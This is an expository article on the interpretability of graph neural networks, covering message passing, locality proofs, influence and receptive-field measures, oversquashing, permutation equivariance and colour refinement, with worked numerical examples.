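# Interpretability of graph neural networks: what locality, permutation equivariance and message passing reveal

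## How graph neural networks compute

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects and the connections between them. GNNs estimate travel times in Google Maps, recommend content on Pinterest and have helped chemists discover antibiotics (Veličković, *Everything is Connected*, 2023). Like any neural network, a GNN is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are fitted to examples during training. The weights come with no description of what they do, and interpretability research tries to supply one. GNNs look like a promising place to try because the graph determines much of the computation before training begins.

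A graph consists of nodes and edges. Each edge joins two nodes, and nodes joined by an edge are called neighbours. Every node has a list of numbers called its feature vector. To represent a graph in a computer, programmers stack the feature vectors into a matrix $X$ with one row per node, and record the edges in an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 in row $u$ and column $v$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$, and a 0 otherwise. Building these matrices requires numbering the nodes, but the numbering is arbitrary and carries no information about the graph.

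Molecules are the standard example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Chemprop* (Heid, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used software package that represents molecules this way. The package encodes each atom by its atomic number, number of bonds, formal charge, chirality, number of attached hydrogens, hybridization, aromaticity and mass. It encodes each bond by its type, whether it is conjugated, whether it is in a ring, and any stereochemical information.

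Tasks on graphs come in three kinds:

- **Node tasks** ask for an output at every node, such as the partial electric charge on each atom.
- **Edge tasks** ask about pairs of nodes. The output may be a property of an existing edge, such as the length of a bond, or a guess at whether an edge exists at all, such as a link between a drug and a disease it might treat.
- **Graph tasks** ask for one output for the whole graph. In 2020 researchers used Chemprop to predict whether a molecule inhibits the growth of *E. coli*, and the work led them to a potential new drug.

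### Message passing

Most GNNs compute by message passing, in which every node repeatedly combines its own state with the states of its neighbours. The usual formula comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight published models were variants of one scheme. Write $h_v^t$ for the state of node $v$ after $t$ layers, starting from its features, $e_{uv}$ for the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$. One layer then does this:

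$$h_v^{t+1}=U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t,\,h_u^t,\,e_{uv})\Big)$$

The message function $M_t$ takes the state of the receiving node, the state of one neighbour and the features of the edge between them, and returns a message. The sum adds up the messages from all neighbours. The result must not depend on the order of the messages, so a mean or a maximum would also work. The update function $U_t$ then computes the node's new state from this total and its old state. In practice $M_t$ and $U_t$ are usually small neural networks, and training adjusts their weights.

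Neither function has a subscript $v$ because every node uses the same functions with the same weights, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size or shape. Sharing weights also provides more training examples from the same data. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of four balls joined to one another by springs, where a single scene provides twelve training examples of how one ball acts on another. The functions do have a subscript $t$ because they may differ from layer to layer. Gilmer and colleagues reused the same weights at every layer in their experiments, but a network with different weights at each layer has a separate rule to interpret for each one.

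For a graph task, the network still has to turn many node states into one output. This step is the readout:

$$\hat y = R(\{h_v^T \mid v\in G\})$$

where $T$ is the number of layers and $R$, like the aggregation, must ignore the order of the nodes. Chemprop by default runs three rounds of message passing with states of 300 numbers, averages the atoms' final states, and feeds the average to an ordinary two-layer network that produces the prediction. (It attaches the messages to bonds, one state for each direction, where Gilmer and colleagues attach them to atoms.) Node tasks need no readout, since the same small classifier can act on each node's final state, and for an edge task the classifier takes the final states of both endpoints.

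How easily a message function can be interpreted depends partly on how much freedom it has. In the simplest GNNs, which Veličković calls convolutional, the graph alone fixes how heavily each neighbour counts. Attentional GNNs compute that weight from the states of the two nodes. In the general form above, the whole message can be any learned function of both states. Each form is more expressive than the last, but Veličković notes that greater expressive power can make a GNN harder to interpret, scale and train stably.

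### A five-node example

Take five nodes in a row, A–B–C–D–E, with a single number as each node's feature: 1, 0, 2, 0, 1. Let each layer add the neighbours' values to the node's own value. In the notation above, the message is the neighbour's state, the aggregation is a sum, and the update is addition. Two layers give:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
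| After layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In the first layer, B goes from 0 to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. In the second layer, C goes from 2 to 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. A readout that sums the final states would return 28.

Because the example involves only addition, it is easy to trace a final value back to the inputs. If the five features are $a$ to $e$, the final state of A is $2a + 2b + c$, and that of C is $a + 2b + 3c + 2d + e$. These coefficients come entirely from the shape of the graph, since nothing in the example has been trained. *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* (2025) points to results showing that popular GNNs can also be useful without trained weights. In these results, one round of untrained message passing lets a network approximate how many neighbours two nodes share, and several rounds capture similarity based on the paths between them.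 So when a trained GNN performs well, some of its performance may come from the graph's structure, and an investigator who studies only the weights would miss that contribution.

### What the architecture assumes

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning method favour some solutions over others before it is given any data. Battaglia and colleagues compare the inductive biases of standard architectures. A fully connected layer has a very weak one, because every input can affect every output through its own weight. A convolutional layer for images builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image.

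A GNN assumes that only nodes joined by an edge interact directly, that the order of the nodes does not matter, and that the same rule applies to every node. A fully connected network would have to learn from examples that order does not matter, and $n$ objects have $n!$ orderings. The GNN's assumptions can be wrong. If two atoms affect each other but no edge joins them, the network can pass information between them only through other nodes, or not at all.

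A network can also learn such patterns without having them built in. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to predict molecular energies and forces without a graph, using only atom types, coordinates and overall properties such as charge. In a transformer, every atom can draw on every other, with weights called attention scores. After training, the scores in the early layers fell off roughly with the square of distance and dropped away at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), about where designers of graph-based models usually set the cutoff by hand. A version with a billion parameters was competitive in accuracy with a physics-based GNN trained on the same data with the same amount of computing.

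It may not matter much for prediction whether locality is built in or learned. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred architectures and found that neither graph networks nor transformers were ahead everywhere. Graph networks that use three-dimensional geometry tend to do well on quantum properties, while transformers have strong results on how tightly molecules bind.

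This matters for interpretability because a missing edge guarantees, on every input, that two nodes don't exchange messages directly, and anyone can check for it before training. Kreiman and colleagues had to measure the transformer's learned pattern after training, as an average over many molecules, and they also found individual parts of the model where attention rose with distance. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that studying attention patterns can often mislead.

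### Three questions about a prediction

"Why did the network output this?" can mean at least three things, and we can use the five-node example to distinguish them. Suppose we want to explain A's final value, 4.

Only the features of A, B and C can affect A's value, because two layers carry information across at most two edges, so changing the features of D or E cannot alter it. We can tell this from the graph and the number of layers, without looking at the weights.

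In this example, A's output is $2a + 2b + c = 4$. A's own feature contributes 2, C's contributes 2, and B's contributes nothing because it is 0. But B is also the only route between A and C. Deleting node B and its edges reduces A's output from 4 to 1. Whether B "mattered" therefore depends on whether the investigator removes its feature or the node itself, and this ambiguity arises even in a network that only adds.

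*What procedure has the network learned?* In this example, each node follows a handwritten rule that adds its neighbours' values to its own, twice. The rule applies to every graph, including untested ones. In a trained network, the weights of $M_t$, $U_t$ and the readout encode the procedure. Even an accurate list of influential inputs does not reveal it, because a network that adds the values and one that takes their maximum could produce the same list.

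Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish research into why a model made a particular decision from research into how it solves a general class of problems. GNN researchers mostly sort explanations by scope. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) separates instance-level explanations, typically maps of which nodes, edges or features drove one prediction, from model-level ones, which summarise what the network has learned across a whole dataset. Other authors call these local and global. In *GnnXemplar* (2025), where the task is node classification, a local explanation covers a single node and a global one covers a whole class of nodes.

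A global explanation need not describe a procedure, though. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of work on dementia, defines a global explanation as something an investigator derives from the trained network and the dataset together, such as the average importance of each brain region over all patients. Such an average can be useful to a neurologist, but unlike a description of the network's own rule, it can change when the patients change and the network stays the same.

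People also want explanations for different purposes. One is to predict what the network will do on a graph it has not yet received. Another is to audit the network, which means checking whether it has a specific fault, such as judging toxicity from a quirk of the training data. An explanation can serve one purpose without serving the other. In a two-layer network on the five-node path, for example, we can certify that E has no influence on A without knowing what value A will take. Conversely, someone who notices that a toxicity model flags every molecule containing chlorine might predict its output perfectly and still have to decide whether the pattern reflects chemistry or a shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues consider advance prediction harder than auditing and more desirable. They count the ability to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, as one mark of understanding a network.

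### The argument for understandable networks

Battaglia and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the behaviour of graph networks "tends to be more interpretable". Their reason was that nodes and edges often stand for things people already understand, such as physical objects. They left the matter there, as a direction for future work. A more ambitious argument rests on the structure of the computation:

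1. Locality limits what can matter. If a network has $L$ layers and no channel that collects information from the whole graph, nothing more than $L$ edges away can affect a node's final state.
2. Permutation equivariance limits what the network can distinguish. Renumbering the nodes renumbers the outputs to match and changes nothing else.
3. The same rule operates at every node, so an investigator can read it once and apply it everywhere.
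4. Therefore GNNs are easier to understand than other neural networks.

Locality and equivariance are mathematical limits on what suitably built networks can do, whatever the training data. An auditor can use them to rule things out, but they don't show how a network uses the inputs and distinctions that remain.

The argument for interpretability depends more on the shared rule, which has to be read only once, but this assumes that the rule is readable. Sharing reduces the number of rules to study, but it doesn't make any of them simple when each state is a vector of 300 numbers. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons in image and language models tend to respond to several unrelated things, so dividing a network into its architectural components does not yield meaningful pieces. The rule inside a GNN might divide more cleanly, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

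Being able to read a network's rule may also not be enough to predict its behaviour. Veličković cites a result by Andreas Loukas that message-passing networks with enough layers, large enough states and suitable initial features can simulate any computation a computer can perform on the same inputs. Some of these networks must therefore behave in ways nobody could predict from the rule without running it. If trained GNNs are easier to predict, it will be because training tends to find simple procedures, which would have to be tested empirically.

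Whether GNNs are easier to interpret also depends on which networks they are compared with. All three premises distinguish them from a fully connected network, but mostly not from a transformer, the architecture that now dominates machine learning. Veličković shows that an attentional GNN on a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes is essentially a transformer. A transformer also ignores order unless it receives information about position, and it applies one rule to every element in a layer. It lacks the sparse graph, so any structural advantage GNNs have over it has to come from locality.

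## Locality: which inputs can affect a prediction and which do

Because of locality, a node's output can depend only on the features of nearby nodes, which form its receptive field. We can define this field exactly using the distance $d(u,v)$, which is the number of edges, or hops, on the shortest path between nodes $u$ and $v$.

### The locality proof

Suppose a network has $L$ layers, and each layer computes a node's new state only from its own state and the states of its neighbours. Then the final state of node $v$ does not depend on the features of any node more than $L$ hops away.

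The proof is by induction on the number of layers. Let $D_t(v)$ be the set of nodes whose features can affect the state of $v$ after $t$ layers. Before the first layer, the state of $v$ is just its own feature vector, so $D_0(v)=\{v\}$. Now suppose that after $t$ layers every node's state depends only on features within $t$ hops of that node. The next layer computes the state of $v$ from the states of $v$ and its neighbours, so

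$$D_{t+1}(v)\subseteq D_t(v)\cup\bigcup_{u\in N(v)}D_t(u)$$

Any node in $D_t(u)$ is at most $t$ hops from $u$, and $u$ is one hop from $v$, so that node is at most $t+1$ hops from $v$. Applying this step $L$ times gives the result.

*Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026) proves a slightly more general version that counts rounds of neighbour aggregation instead of layers. Steps that act on each node separately don't enlarge the receptive field, and neither do parallel branches unless one feeds into another. But a single layer can contain many rounds. Stable-ChebNet, one of the networks Bianchi tested, has one graph layer that reaches 20 hops, so counting only layers would underestimate its receptive field.

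An auditor can apply the result without an explainer, a method that takes a trained network and a prediction and returns the inputs responsible for that prediction. If an explainer attributes a node prediction in a three-layer network to an atom six bonds away, the attribution is wrong.

How much of the input locality rules out depends on the graph. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs of peptides (short chains of amino acids) that average 57 hops from end to end, so three layers cannot reach most of a typical molecule. But if everyone in a social network has 100 contacts and these rarely overlap, three layers can reach nearly a million people.

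For a graph task, the proof excludes no node, because the readout uses every node's state. Locality may still limit which nodes the network can combine. Two nodes more than $2L$ hops apart never fall in the same receptive field, so if the readout only adds up one number per node, the effect of changing one cannot depend on the other. Chemprop has no such limit, because it feeds the average of the atoms' states into another neural network.

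### Ways around the limit

Many GNNs include something that lets information travel further. A virtual node is an extra node joined to all the others, which puts any two nodes within two hops of each other. Global attention, as in a transformer, lets every node draw on every other in a single layer. Rewiring adds edges to the graph, and the proof then applies to the new graph, where distances are shorter. Normalisation can also break locality if it rescales each state using an average over the whole graph. (Batch normalisation usually doesn't, because after training it uses stored averages that no longer depend on the input.)

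Information about distant nodes can also enter through the features. Many networks receive positional encodings, which describe a node's place in the whole graph. In the molecular dataset that Bianchi used, each atom's features included its distance from the molecule's centre of mass, which depends on every atom. Bianchi removed this feature before testing whether networks used distant atoms.

A subtler exception arises when the graph itself changes, because the proof assumes that only the features do. In some networks, an edge just outside the receptive field can affect the prediction. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a popular design, divides each message by the square root of the product of the sender's and the receiver's numbers of neighbours. Under this rule, deleting D from the five-node path A–B–C–D–E would change A's output after two layers, even though changing D's features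 would not, because C would have fewer neighbours and its message to B would be larger.

### Measuring influence

Being in the receptive field means only that a node could affect the output. To find out how much it does, researchers usually ask how fast the output changes when they change the node's features slightly. Let $s_v$ be a single number that summarises the output at $v$, such as a predicted charge, or the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. The influence of node $u$ is then the size of the derivative

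$$a_v(u)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial s_v}{\partial x_u}\right\rVert$$

where $x_u$ is the feature vector of $u$. The table of all such derivatives is called the Jacobian. Adding up the influence at each distance, and dividing by the total, gives the distance profile:

$$p_v(r)=\frac{\sum_{u:\,d(u,v)=r}a_v(u)}{\sum_{u}a_v(u)}$$

The realized range $R_q(v)$ is the smallest radius that contains at least a fraction $q$ of the influence. For example, $R_{90}$ is the radius that contains 90%.

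On the five-node path, C's output after two layers is $a+2b+3c+2d+e$, so the nodes' influences on it are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which total 9. Three ninths of the influence comes from C itself, four ninths from the nodes one hop away and two ninths from the nodes two hops away. Seven ninths therefore comes from within one hop, so $R_{50}$ is 1 and $R_{90}$ is 2.

Bamberger and colleagues instead use the average distance of the influence, which for C is 8/9 of a hop. They require, among other things, that an output which depends only on a node $r$ hops away has range $r$, and that the ranges of separate interactions add up. They prove that, for linear functions with one number per node, only the sum of each influence times its distance meets these requirements. Dividing this sum by the total influence gives the average.

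Both summaries lose information. A network with 90% of its influence at the node itself and 10% at ten hops has an average distance of 1, the same as a network that uses only immediate neighbours. Dividing by the total also hides how sensitive the output is overall. However, *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) warns that the raw derivative can overstate one node's importance if the output is highly sensitive to every node.

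### Why averaging spreads influence slowly

The coefficients 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 count two-step walks, where each step either crosses an edge or stays at the same node. Three such walks go from C back to C, but only one goes from E to C. As layers are added, the number of walks that stay near their starting node grows much faster than the number that move directly away from it.

Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, worked this out for an infinite path on which each layer adds the two neighbours' values. The coefficients are the rows of Pascal's triangle, and the most distant nodes have an exponentially small share of the influence. The rule from the five-node example behaves similarly. On a long path, 95% of the influence comes from nodes within 8 hops after 24 layers, and within 16 hops after 96 layers.

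Doubling the range took four times as many layers. Random walks usually behave this way, since after $T$ steps a walk is typically about $\sqrt{T}$ steps from where it started. Bianchi proves a general version of this result for networks that repeatedly average over neighbours, on graphs where random walks spread at this rate.

The slowness comes from averaging, and other local computations can be faster. Chebyshev filters, which Stable-ChebNet uses, also pass information one edge at a time, but they subtract as well as add, so contributions from nearby nodes can cancel. Bianchi shows that the number of updates these filters need to approximate a long-range average grows nearly in proportion to its range.

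### Oversquashing, oversmoothing and short reach

Researchers often blame the loss of distant information on oversquashing. The computer scientists Uri Alon and Eran Yahav coined the term for what happens when a network has to compress information from a rapidly growing number of nodes into a state of fixed size. Later work tied it to the Jacobian through bounds like the one in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026):

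$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_v^t}{\partial h_u^0}\right\rVert\le c^{\,t}\,(S^t)_{vu}$$

Here $c$ depends on the network's weights, width and activation function, and $S$ is a matrix that records how the network weights each edge. For the five-node example, $c$ is 1 and the row of $S^2$ for node C is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. If no walk of $t$ steps connects $u$ to $v$, the right-hand side is 0, which is the locality result. If only a few such walks connect them, the bound is small unless the weights are large.

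The term "oversquashing" has since come to cover two problems. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, want researchers to stop using it and to distinguish computational from topological bottlenecks. A computational bottleneck is a large computation tree, formed by unrolling a node's neighbourhood one layer at a time and counting a node again whenever a new walk reaches it. In their illustration, a receptive field of nine nodes produces a tree of 24 nodes. A topological bottleneck is a narrow passage in the graph itself, such as a single edge between two large clusters. A square grid has no narrow passage, but its computation trees grow very quickly and the influence of one corner on the opposite one fades.

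Two other problems, underreaching and oversmoothing, can look similar. In underreaching, the receptive field is too small, and nodes beyond it have exactly zero influence. In oversmoothing, node states become more alike as layers are added, so the network can no longer tell nodes apart. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica dispute that this is inevitable. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, they found that doubling the weights reversed the trend in several architectures, and that two standard measures of smoothness often gave conflicting results. States can also become similar within each class while the classes stay distinct, which does not harm classification.

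Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, isolated the compression problem with a task that requires information to travel only two hops. They joined $n$ source nodes and $n$ target nodes to one central node. Each target must output the label of the source with the matching identifier. Two layers are enough in principle, but all the information has to pass through the central node's state. The accuracy of standard GNNs fell as $n$ grew, while a transformer scored 100% at every size, up to 200 sources and 200 targets. Only one message-passing design, which uses attention, reached 90% at the largest size, and it was much harder to train.

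Mishayev and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many numbers the central node's states must contain. For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, the bound is only about 21 numbers in total. They tested states of up to 1,024 numbers, so a shortage of space can't be the whole explanation. They suspect the main difficulty is learning to pack a large unordered collection into one vector without distorting it.

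### How far trained networks reach

Bamberger and colleagues first tested their measure on artificial tasks whose range they knew. As networks learned a task accurately, their average range approached the task's range. The researchers then measured the range of networks trained on a popular benchmark for long-range prediction.

In one of its datasets, where each node is a patch of an image, ordinary message-passing networks ended up with an average range of 2 to 3 hops. A pure transformer and GraphGPS, which combines message passing with global attention, reached about 10 hops. Networks with longer ranges tended to be more accurate, so the task probably needs distant information.

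The peptide datasets gave the opposite result. The message-passing networks had an average range of about 1 hop, on graphs 57 hops across, and they beat both networks with global attention. GraphGPS had an average range of 19 hops on one peptide task, close to the average distance of 21 hops between two atoms. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that its attention may just be averaging over the whole molecule. They conclude that these tasks, which researchers had long used to test long-range ability, may be mostly local. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is a correlation across six models that differ in more than their range. The range was also measured before the readout, which pools every atom's state.

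Someone trying to explain the message-passing networks' atom states should therefore start with the adjacent atoms, even where the receptive field is much larger.

### The same receptive field, different behaviour

Bianchi distinguishes four ways in which a network can fail to use distant information properly:

1. The *support limit* is the receptive field itself, which makes some interactions impossible.
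2. The *approximation gap* appears when a network is meant to run an update until it settles but stops early. In one experiment, a network that had settled had an $R_{90}$ of 23 hops. With the same weights, stopping after 20 updates reduced this to 7, and even 160 updates gave only 18.
3. The *alignment gap* is the difference between the distances a task calls for and the distances the trained network uses.
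4. The *execution gap* comes from the way the computer runs the finished network, for example from rounding.

To separate the inputs that can affect a prediction from those that do, Bianchi built tasks with known answers. In the copying task, a path contains a marked source with one of five labels, a marked query, and three distractors with irrelevant labels. The network has to output the source's label at the query. Bianchi trained networks with the source and query 2 to 10 hops apart, then tested them at longer distances. In the averaging task, every node has to output a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that decrease slowly with distance. Bianchi trained the networks separately on each task.

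| Network | Receptive field | Copying accuracy at 15 hops | Copying accuracy at 20 hops | $R_{90}$ when averaging | Error when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 hops | 99.7% | 95.4% | 13.8 | 0.023 |
| GatedGCN | 20 hops | 20.0% | 20.0% | 10.1 | 0.126 |
| MP-SSM | 20 hops | 20.0% | 21.1% | 7.5 | 0.160 |
| AMP | 20 hops | 19.5% | 19.6% | 3.7 | 0.456 |
| GraphGPS | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 48.0 | 0.265 |

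Random guessing among the five labels gives 20% accuracy. The first four networks have the same receptive field, and all of them copied almost perfectly at the distances they had trained on. At 15 hops, three of the four did no better than chance. Stable-ChebNet kept working up to 20 hops, then dropped to 20.0% at 21, exactly where it must fail according to the locality proof.

The realized ranges of these four networks on the averaging task differ by nearly a factor of four. AMP has the shortest because it learns how many of its 20 layers to use, and it mostly used 3 to 7. Among the four, networks with longer ranges had smaller errors, but a fifth network, GraphGPS, had by far the longest range and a larger error than three of them. Another network, which solved the task almost perfectly, had an $R_{90}$ of about 20 hops, so GraphGPS was using information from much farther away than the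 task required.

The most controlled comparison involves two filters that have the same 20-hop receptive field and can represent exactly the same functions. Both are polynomials of degree 20, but one is built from Chebyshev polynomials and the other from plain powers. After training on short distances, the Chebyshev filter copied labels with 99.7% accuracy at 20 hops and the other with 19.3%. The difference therefore comes from how easily training finds the right function, which an auditor can't determine from the graph and the architecture.

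Average accuracy can hide these failures too. In a related task, less than 2% of the correct response (in squared size) came from beyond 20 hops. Networks with a 20-hop receptive field missed that entire part, which barely affected their overall error.

### What gradients miss

A derivative describes what happens when one input changes by a tiny amount. Suppose an output is the larger of two features, currently 5 and 4. The derivative with respect to the second is zero, but if we removed the first, the second would determine the output. Shapley values account for such cases because they are computed from combinations of inputs. A small derivative also does not guarantee that a larger change would leave the prediction the same. Robustness certificates provide that guarantee.

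The five-node path shows another limitation. A's output is $2a+2b+c$, so by this measure A and B influence it equally. Earlier, B's feature contributed nothing to the output, but deleting B cut the output from 4 to 1, and the measure matches neither result.

Inputs can also keep influencing a prediction when the network loses useful information from them. In the experiment by Mishayev and colleagues, accuracy fell as the number of sources grew, but the gradients shrank only slightly. Similarly, when Bianchi ran the trained Stable-ChebNet with less precise arithmetic, its outputs on the averaging task changed by about 18% while its realized range stayed almost the same. In another network, cutting a calculation short increased the realized range from 20 to 39 hops but made the predictions far worse.

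A distance profile also doesn't identify which nodes matter, because it lumps together all nodes at the same distance. A network could have the right profile while relying on distractors that are as far away as the relevant nodes.

A more direct test is to change an input and see whether the output responds as it should. This also works for inputs such as atom types, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts. In the copying task, Bianchi replaced only the source's label. When the source was 15 hops from the query, GatedGCN and AMP never changed their predictions. MP-SSM rarely followed the new label, but changing a distractor altered its answer about half the time. All three copied correctly again when Bianchi moved the query to within 10 hops of the source on the same graphs, so the size of the graph did not cause the failures.

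Nobody knows the correct distance profile for real molecules, so Bianchi designed a test that doesn't need one. The molecules came from a benchmark introduced in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025), on which deeper networks tended to do better. This suggests distant atoms help predict an atom's charge, but deeper networks differ in other ways too. Bianchi looked for pairs of atoms in different molecules whose surroundings were identical out to 2, 3 or 4 bonds, and used trained networks to predict which atom had the larger charge. Each network first received the whole molecules and then only the identical surroundings, which allowed at most 50% accuracy.

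There were 240 usable pairs. Given whole molecules, GRIT, a network with global attention, was correct 69% of the time, compared with 62% for a 20-layer GatedGCN and 51% for a three-layer GatedGCN. On pairs that matched out to 3 or 4 bonds, the three-layer network scored exactly 50%, as the locality proof requires. However, its average error over all the test molecules was lower than that of four networks that did benefit from distant atoms.

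## Permutation equivariance: what the network cannot tell apart

Besides locality, message-passing networks have permutation equivariance, which means that renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs. We can state this exactly with a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the feature matrix $X$ by $P$ reorders its rows, and $PAP^\top$ reorders the rows and columns of the adjacency matrix to match. The pair $(PX, PAP^\top)$ therefore describes the same graph with its nodes renumbered. A network $f$ with one output per node is permutation equivariant if, for every $P$,

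$$f(PX,\,PAP^\top)=P\,f(X,A)$$

A network $g$ with one output for the whole graph is permutation invariant if $g(PX, PAP^\top)=g(X,A)$.

### Why message passing guarantees equivariance

Every node uses the same functions, so no weight belongs to a particular node number. The aggregation depends only on the multiset of the neighbours' states, a collection in which repeats count but order doesn't. Renumbering the nodes changes neither a node's own state nor this multiset, so the layer computes the same new state for each node, though it may be stored in a different row. Each layer is therefore equivariant, and so is any stack of layers. Adding a readout that ignores order makes the whole network invariant, whatever its weights.

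Some renumberings, called automorphisms, leave the graph unchanged, so that $PX=X$ and $PAP^\top=A$. Equivariance then gives $f(X,A)=P\,f(X,A)$, so nodes that trade places must have equal outputs. Reversing the five-node path A–B–C–D–E, with features 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, swaps A with E and B with D. The path's final states were 4, 6, 8, 6, 4, and every other message-passing network would also give equal outputs to A and E, and to B and D. If E's feature were 3 instead of 1, the reversal would no longer be an automorphism and the outputs could differ.

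Symmetry is common in molecules. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, found at least one non-trivial automorphism in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, a dataset for predicting which compounds cause genetic mutations. Other kinds of graph may have few symmetries, since *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks* (2023) notes that real-world graphs tend to be asymmetric.

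### Colour refinement and computation trees

A network can also fail to distinguish nodes that no automorphism exchanges. To find all such nodes, we can use colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman procedure:

1. Give two nodes the same colour if they have the same features.
2. For each node, record its colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Give two nodes the same new colour if their records match.
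4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group of same-coloured nodes splits.

If all nodes in the earlier five-node path have identical features, they start with the same colour. The first round separates the ends, A and E, which have one neighbour each, from the other three nodes, which have two. The second round separates C from B and D, because only B and D are next to an end. The third round changes nothing, so the final groups are {A, E}, {B, D} and {C}. On a graph with $n$ nodes, the procedure always settles in fewer than $n$ rounds.

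A node's colour after $L$ rounds describes its computation tree of depth $L$, in which each node of the graph appears once for every walk that reaches it from the root. In B's tree, for example, B appears again below A. Two nodes have the same colour after $L$ rounds exactly when their trees of depth $L$ match, including the features.

Researchers use the same idea to simplify biological networks. *Fibration symmetries uncover the building blocks of biological networks* (2020) merges all genes with matching input trees into one representative, which shrinks the network and preserves its dynamics. An auditor of a GNN could similarly check one node of each colour instead of every node. This can help even when a graph has no nontrivial automorphisms. *Quasifibrations of Graphs to Find Symmetries in Biological Networks* (2021) gives an example of such a graph, a directed one, whose nodes still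 fall into groups with matching input trees.

### The limit on every network

If two nodes have the same colour after $L$ rounds, every $L$-layer message-passing network gives them the same output, even if the nodes are in different graphs.

The proof is by induction. Before the first layer, nodes with the same colour have the same features and therefore the same state. Now suppose that nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds have the same state after $t$ layers, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. By the definition of the procedure, $u$ and $v$ also had the same colour after $t$ rounds, and we can pair each neighbour of $u$ with a neighbour of $v$ that had the same colour. By the induction assumption, $u$ and $v$ have equal states after $t$ layers, and so do the paired neighbours. The next layer applies the same functions to the same inputs, so $u$ and $v$ have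 equal states after $t+1$ layers.

Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, credits this result to two research groups that proved it independently. They also proved a converse: for graphs up to any given size, there is a GNN that separates every pair of nodes that colour refinement separates. The aggregation matters here. A mean, for example, can't distinguish a node with two neighbours in some state from a node with three neighbours in that state, whereas a sum can. The converse also only says that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. (Colour refinement has a close counterpart in formal logic, which makes it possible to write down some of the properties that GNNs can compute.)

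The limit applies only if the starting colours include everything that a layer uses. The GCN, for instance, scales its messages by how many neighbours the nodes have. When Xu and colleagues left these counts out of the starting colours, only 42.5% of the node pairs that should have had identical states had them.

### A ring and two triangles

The standard example of this limit compares a ring of six nodes with two separate triangles, where all twelve nodes have the same features. Every node has two neighbours, so all nodes have the same colour in every round and the same state after every layer. The readout receives six copies of that state from either graph, so it returns the same output for both, however many layers the network has.

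This also happens with real molecules. Decalin is two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl is two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbon atoms, and colour refinement cannot distinguish them if it starts from the element and the number of attached hydrogens. Chemprop can, because one of its bond features records whether a bond is in a ring, and the central bond is in a ring in decalin but not in bicyclopentyl. The feature would not help with the ring and the triangles, where every bond is in a ring.

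Some GNNs keep a state for each tuple of $k$ nodes instead of each node. They can distinguish more graphs, but Grohe cites a proof that, however large $k$ is, some different graphs still produce identical results. The number of states also grows as $n^k$, where $n$ is the number of nodes.

### Which explanations this rules out

A GNN whose only inputs are the elements, the hydrogen counts and the bonds makes the same prediction for decalin and bicyclopentyl. Explaining its prediction for decalin by saying that it recognised six-membered rings must therefore be wrong, because bicyclopentyl has none.

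Automorphisms also constrain how an explainer should score the parts of a graph. If an automorphism swaps two atoms, they play exactly the same role in the network's prediction for the whole molecule. An explainer that ranks one above the other is adding a distinction that the network does not make. (Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among inputs, satisfy a related symmetry axiom.)

An automorphism forces the nodes it swaps to have equal influence on a given node's output only if it leaves that node in place. In the five-node example, reversing the path leaves C in place, so B and D must have equal influence on C's output (both 2). But the reversal moves A, so A and E can have different influences on A's output (2 and 0, respectively).

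Nodes with the same colour can still deserve different scores. One example is a graph containing a triangle and a separate six-node ring, where every feature is 1. The network has three layers, each of which adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, and its output is the sum of the final states. All nine nodes have the same final state, 27, but deleting a triangle node reduces the output by 65, while deleting a ring node reduces it by 67. An explainer that scores nodes by deletion would be right to score these two differently.

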